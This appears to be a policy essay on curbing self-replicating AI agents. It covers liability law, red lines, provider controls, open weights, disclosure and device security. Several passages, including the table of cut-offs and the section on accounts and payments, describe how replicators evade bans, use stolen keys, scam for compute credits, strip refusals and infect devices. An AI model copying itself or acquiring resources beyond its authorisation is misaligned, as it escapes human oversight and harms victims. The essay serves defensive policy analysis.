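Prosecution also comes late. In 2017, three men pleaded guilty in the US to creating the Mirai botnet. One of them had published its source code the year before, and other criminals were already running their own versions. Copies of a self-sustaining replicator would not even need new operators. The threat of prison may still deter hobbyists with a reputation and a career to lose, but it has little effect on a state's own hackers or criminals in a country that won't extradite them.

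### A replicator that rents its servers

These laws punish unauthorised access and interference, and copying by itself involves neither. An agent could open an account honestly, pay its bills and start a second agent without breaking any of them. A hosting company could forbid such agents in its terms of use, but breaking that rule would probably not be a crime in the US. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, partly because a broad reading could make millions of people criminals for ignoring a website's terms.

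Other laws cover what the agent does with its servers, such as fraud or sending spam. Software has no legal personality, so anyone it harms has to sue a person or a company. Courts have been unsympathetic to defendants who blame the software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline pay damages for the chatbot's bad advice. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

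The California law still lets defendants argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Suppose a tenth-generation copy, with altered instructions and a different company's model, defrauds a pensioner. The builder could say that nobody could have predicted this, and the pensioner could reply that the builder chose to release something that changes and cannot be recalled. It is unclear which side would win, and even if the pensioner won, they might recover little if the builder is anonymous or has no money.

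Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, would put more of the liability on AI companies. "We could have liabilities like any other product," he says in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The EU has moved towards this with a directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and people injured by a defect need not prove that the maker was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would apply to a company that sold agents but probably not to a hobbyist who gave the code away.

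### Laws and red lines that mention self-replication

The recitals of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which explain the law but impose no duties, list models that copy themselves among the risks that deserve attention. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, must assess and reduce such risks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Someone who removes a model's refusals for tens of dollars uses far less than that.

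California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to developers of the largest models. The catastrophic risks they must plan for include a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but only if the incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. A replicator that did only as much harm as an ordinary computer virus might not meet that threshold. One that copied itself because its user told it to would not, at first, be evading anyone's control. Neither law makes it an offence to release a replicator.

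Scientists have proposed stricter rules, known as red lines. A 2024 consensus statement by Bengio and others would forbid AI systems from copying themselves without human approval. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include a ban on systems that can replicate without explicit human authorisation. Neither document has legal force, and both leave a gap for deliberate builders, who authorise the first copy themselves. The older Asilomar principles, which many AI researchers endorsed in 2017, handle this case better because they call for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to self-replicate, regardless of who approves them.

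People also disagree about where the red line for self-replication is. The first Fudan University paper said that two models had crossed it. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* replied that the systems had not technically met METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, and asked what kinds of red line there are and which systems can cross them.

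A rule against systems that are *able* to replicate would arguably cover several public Qwen models, given their results in the Palisade tests, and nobody can recall those models. A rule against *releasing* a replicator would be easier to apply. It could require anyone who runs self-copying agents to register as their owner, cap their number and keep a working way to stop them. Moloch Research would presumably ignore such a rule, but it would give hosting companies a clear legal reason to remove Moloch's agents.

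### Accounts, identity checks and payments

Companies can act without a new law. An agent that earns enough to cover its own costs depends on several companies, and each can cut off something it needs.

| Who can act | What they can cut off | How a builder might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The account through which the agent calls the model | A stolen key or an open-weight model |
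| Cloud company | The server | A false identity or hijacked machines |
| Stablecoin issuer | The tokens in a wallet | Bitcoin, which has no issuer |
| Agent platform such as Conway | Servers, model access and credit, all at once | Running the published code elsewhere |

Model providers are best placed to detect the first API-based replicators. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects these agents to call leading commercial models, whose providers can look for many accounts sending nearly identical instructions. The essay also expects the agents to rely less on commercial models as open models improve, and eventually to run their own, so monitoring is most useful now. Monitoring has no effect on a worm like the Toronto prototype, and Guan and colleagues call commercial providers' controls "structurally irrelevant" to stopping it.

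Account bans also fail when the account belongs to someone else, as with the stolen keys that "Skynet" was designed to use. The provider can cancel a stolen key, but this also cuts off the customer who owns it, and the agent may have another. An agent could also get around bans through fraud. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers describing a possible replicator that "scams people for compute credits". Each account would then belong to a real customer who had passed every check.

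Cloud companies could ask for more proof of identity. AISI, the UK institute behind RepliBench, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models did well at tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's interface, but struggled more with copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access to them. An online form is therefore a weak obstacle, but no model had passed RepliBench's simulated identity check.

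Someone who builds a replicator on purpose can pass an identity check with their own passport, though the check would give the cloud company a name to contact and a victim someone to sue. A check made only when an account is opened would also miss later copies, because a parent agent can rent servers for all of them on one account. Limiting how many servers a new account can start without a person's approval would slow copying more. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but this would not cover American builders.

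Payments are easier to control than Automaton's design suggests. Its agents pay in stablecoins, and the issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in 2025, will require issuers to be able to do this under a lawful order. But somebody first has to connect the wallet to a replicator, and each Automaton child gets a new wallet. The parent's first payment to the child is public on the blockchain, so investigators could follow a family of agents from wallet to wallet until the money reached a service that mixes many people's funds. If an agent pays in bitcoin, as Alby's did, there is no issuer to freeze its money.

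Conway has more power over replicators than any of these firms because it supplies its agents' servers and models. The company could limit each agent to a few children, require a named person to approve every new generation, or shut down an entire family when one member commits fraud. Schneier rejects the idea that nobody can stop a runaway AI, telling Scripps News that "it's possible to turn companies off". He is right about agents on Conway's cloud. He also says that AI is equipment that stops when someone turns the power off, but this is less helpful when the equipment is a television box at home and its owner doesn't know it is infected.

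### Who may publish weights?

Account bans can't stop a builder who has already downloaded a model, so some people want controls on which weights companies publish. The 2026 debate in Washington has mostly been about China, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan site hostile to Anthropic. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese firms that secretly train their models on the output of American ones on an industrial scale. Senators Cassidy and Rosen want a public list of AI models from adversarial nations, and federal agencies would need an exemption to use those models.

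These proposals would do little about replicators. The first is meant to protect intellectual property, and the second covers only what the government uses. Neither would stop a private person from running GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that spread across Anthropic's test devices, or an American model with the same abilities.

Mandatory safety testing would be more relevant, and Anthropic supports it. The company also says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. Freedom Bunker suspects that Anthropic's warnings are meant to justify tests that would burden its open competitors but not Anthropic, which doesn't publish weights. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest. That doesn't show that the tests would fail, but it is a good reason to have someone other than a competitor design them.

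Both large and small companies oppose restrictions. According to Freedom Bunker, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face backed a letter urging policymakers not to rush, and nearly 200 startups warned the White House that a ban on Chinese models would hurt American companies more than the laboratories that make the models. The case for openness is strong, though these companies also have commercial reasons to support it. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and customers need not fear that a provider will raise its prices or withdraw the model. Outside researchers can examine and alter the weights, and the Toronto experiment and much of what is known about removing refusals came from people with that access. If only a few companies could hold capable models, they would also have great power over everyone else.

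In 2024, the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It judged a release by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and ordinary tools. By this test, restricting another model as capable as Qwen3.6-27B would achieve very little against replicators, because that model is already public. The case for restricting a model is stronger if it can break into well-defended networks and no public model can.

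Before each release, a developer could test whether the model can replicate itself, using a version with its refusals removed. If the model is far more capable at this than any that people can already download, the developer could delay publishing it. The delay would be short unless the leading Chinese developers did the same, but it would still give defenders some warning and would burden users much less than a general ban.

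### Replication in the companies' own rules

Such a test would matter more if a company's rules set consequences for the result. As Air and colleagues report, Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened the link between test results and consequences. Both companies explain some of their reasoning in their policies.

In 2024, Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint. It said that a model reaching the checkpoint would prompt further testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically trigger a higher safety standard. On this view, replication is a sign that more dangerous abilities may be close. Anthropic also added a separate threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

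Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The company put replication on a second list, of abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet all these conditions. Its description of replication includes copying on a user's instructions, so the company had considered deliberate builders. But the category covers only severe harm that a model could cause without using abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere, such as hacking.

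This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same danger twice. The hacking category would cover a worm that breaks into its machines, but not an agent that rents servers and earns the money to pay for them. Criminal law also covers that kind of agent least. It has become easier to meet the condition that a danger be measurable since 2025, because the Palisade and Toronto experiments both measured complete replication, though only on easy targets.

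Even a strict threshold would bind only the company that adopted it, and a builder could still use other developers' models.

### What researchers publish

Researchers who test replicators also have to decide how much to share. Air and colleagues published their code, their instructions to the agents and records of the runs, so other teams can repeat the experiment, look for mistakes and check whether the next model does better. The extra risk is probably modest, because the models and the two harnesses that the Qwen agents used were already public, the targets were artificial, and the agents never had to search the internet for victims.

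Guan and colleagues did not release the Toronto worm's code, and their paper omits the model's name and important parts of the harness. Canadian science, security and defence authorities advised them on what to disclose. Guan's team is working with the university on a way to vet researchers who want the code for defensive work. They still thought keeping the result secret would be unethical, because criminals and states are probably doing similar work and defenders need time to prepare.

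The two decisions can be reconciled. The Toronto harness made a fairly weak model into an effective worm, so it is the part that would help an attacker most. But without access to it, outsiders cannot fully check the 62% result, and defenders cannot test a detection system against the real worm. Vetting people for access would solve much of this if it were quick and included people outside well-known universities.

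Publishing code cannot be undone: Mirai's source code appeared online in 2016, and arresting its creators did not remove it. Automaton's code is public too. Britain can prosecute some publishers under the Computer Misuse Act, which makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it in an attack. This offence would be hard to apply to a program whose written constitution forbids breaking into other systems, even though anyone may delete the constitution.

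### Making devices harder to infect

Better-protected devices and networks help against any replicator that steals its machines, whoever built it and whichever model it uses. They also help against ordinary malware, which matters because some experts doubt Anthropic's warning. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the warning. Even if he is right, closing open ports on two million television boxes would have been worthwhile, because Kimwolf had already infected that many.

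Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, also sees continuity with older botnets. Mirai ran on many kinds of device, but someone had to at least recompile the program for each new type of chip. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says AI could take over that work and "change the economics between attackers and defenders". He does not think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. If he is right about the economics, obscure devices would no longer be too much trouble to attack, and manufacturers of small product lines would need to take security as seriously as manufacturers of large ones do.

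Since April 2024, UK law has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices and required manufacturers to say how long they will provide security updates. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will go further by requiring makers of connected products to fix security flaws throughout a stated support period, normally at least five years.

Rules against default passwords block only one way of breaking into devices. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed a botnet program called TuxBot v3 that tries 1,496 username and password combinations. It also contains attacks on software flaws in more than 30 families of devices, which a ban on default passwords does not stop. The new rules also do not fix devices that people already own. Schneier tells Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another one, and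 that shoppers have few ways of knowing which devices are safe.

Companies have more options, because they control their own networks. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing a network into small sections, so that one captured machine can reach few others, and requiring a fresh login for each request. They also suggest using AI to find flaws before an attacker does. Companies need to patch quickly, because the researchers' worm could exploit a newly published flaw within hours. Many take weeks to test and install an update, and a worm could keep attacking the same machine during that time.

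Internet providers can act for customers who have no security staff. Anthropic suggested that they look for unusual traffic, such as downloads of several gigabytes to a streaming box, according to Scripps News. Download size alone would be a poor signal, because watching a film also uses gigabytes. A box that *sends* gigabytes to a neighbour, or exchanges data with 14 other boxes all day, would stand out more. The provider could then quarantine the customer's connection, which worked well against Mirai.

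Internet providers have little reason to quarantine infected devices unprompted. They would pay for the monitoring and for calls from angry customers, while most of the benefit would go to potential victims on other networks. A regulator could require quarantine or share its cost. It would also need to limit what providers may inspect, since monitoring could reveal a lot about what people do at home. Schneier objects that Anthropic's list puts the burden on device makers and internet providers and excuses AI developers. He has a point about who should pay, but a provider can disconnect an infected device within minutes, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

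Defenders would also have to keep up with copies that improve. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents that inherited notes from earlier attempts raised their success rate from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Scripps News. If a flaw went unpatched for a month, copies that pass on notes this way would have time to learn to exploit it reliably.

When owners don't act, governments sometimes clean the devices themselves. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with court approval, had remotely deleted malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers had been using. Most were old models whose makers no longer issued updates. The FBI also blocked the routers from reconnecting to the botnet, but restarting a router removed that protection and left it open to infection again.
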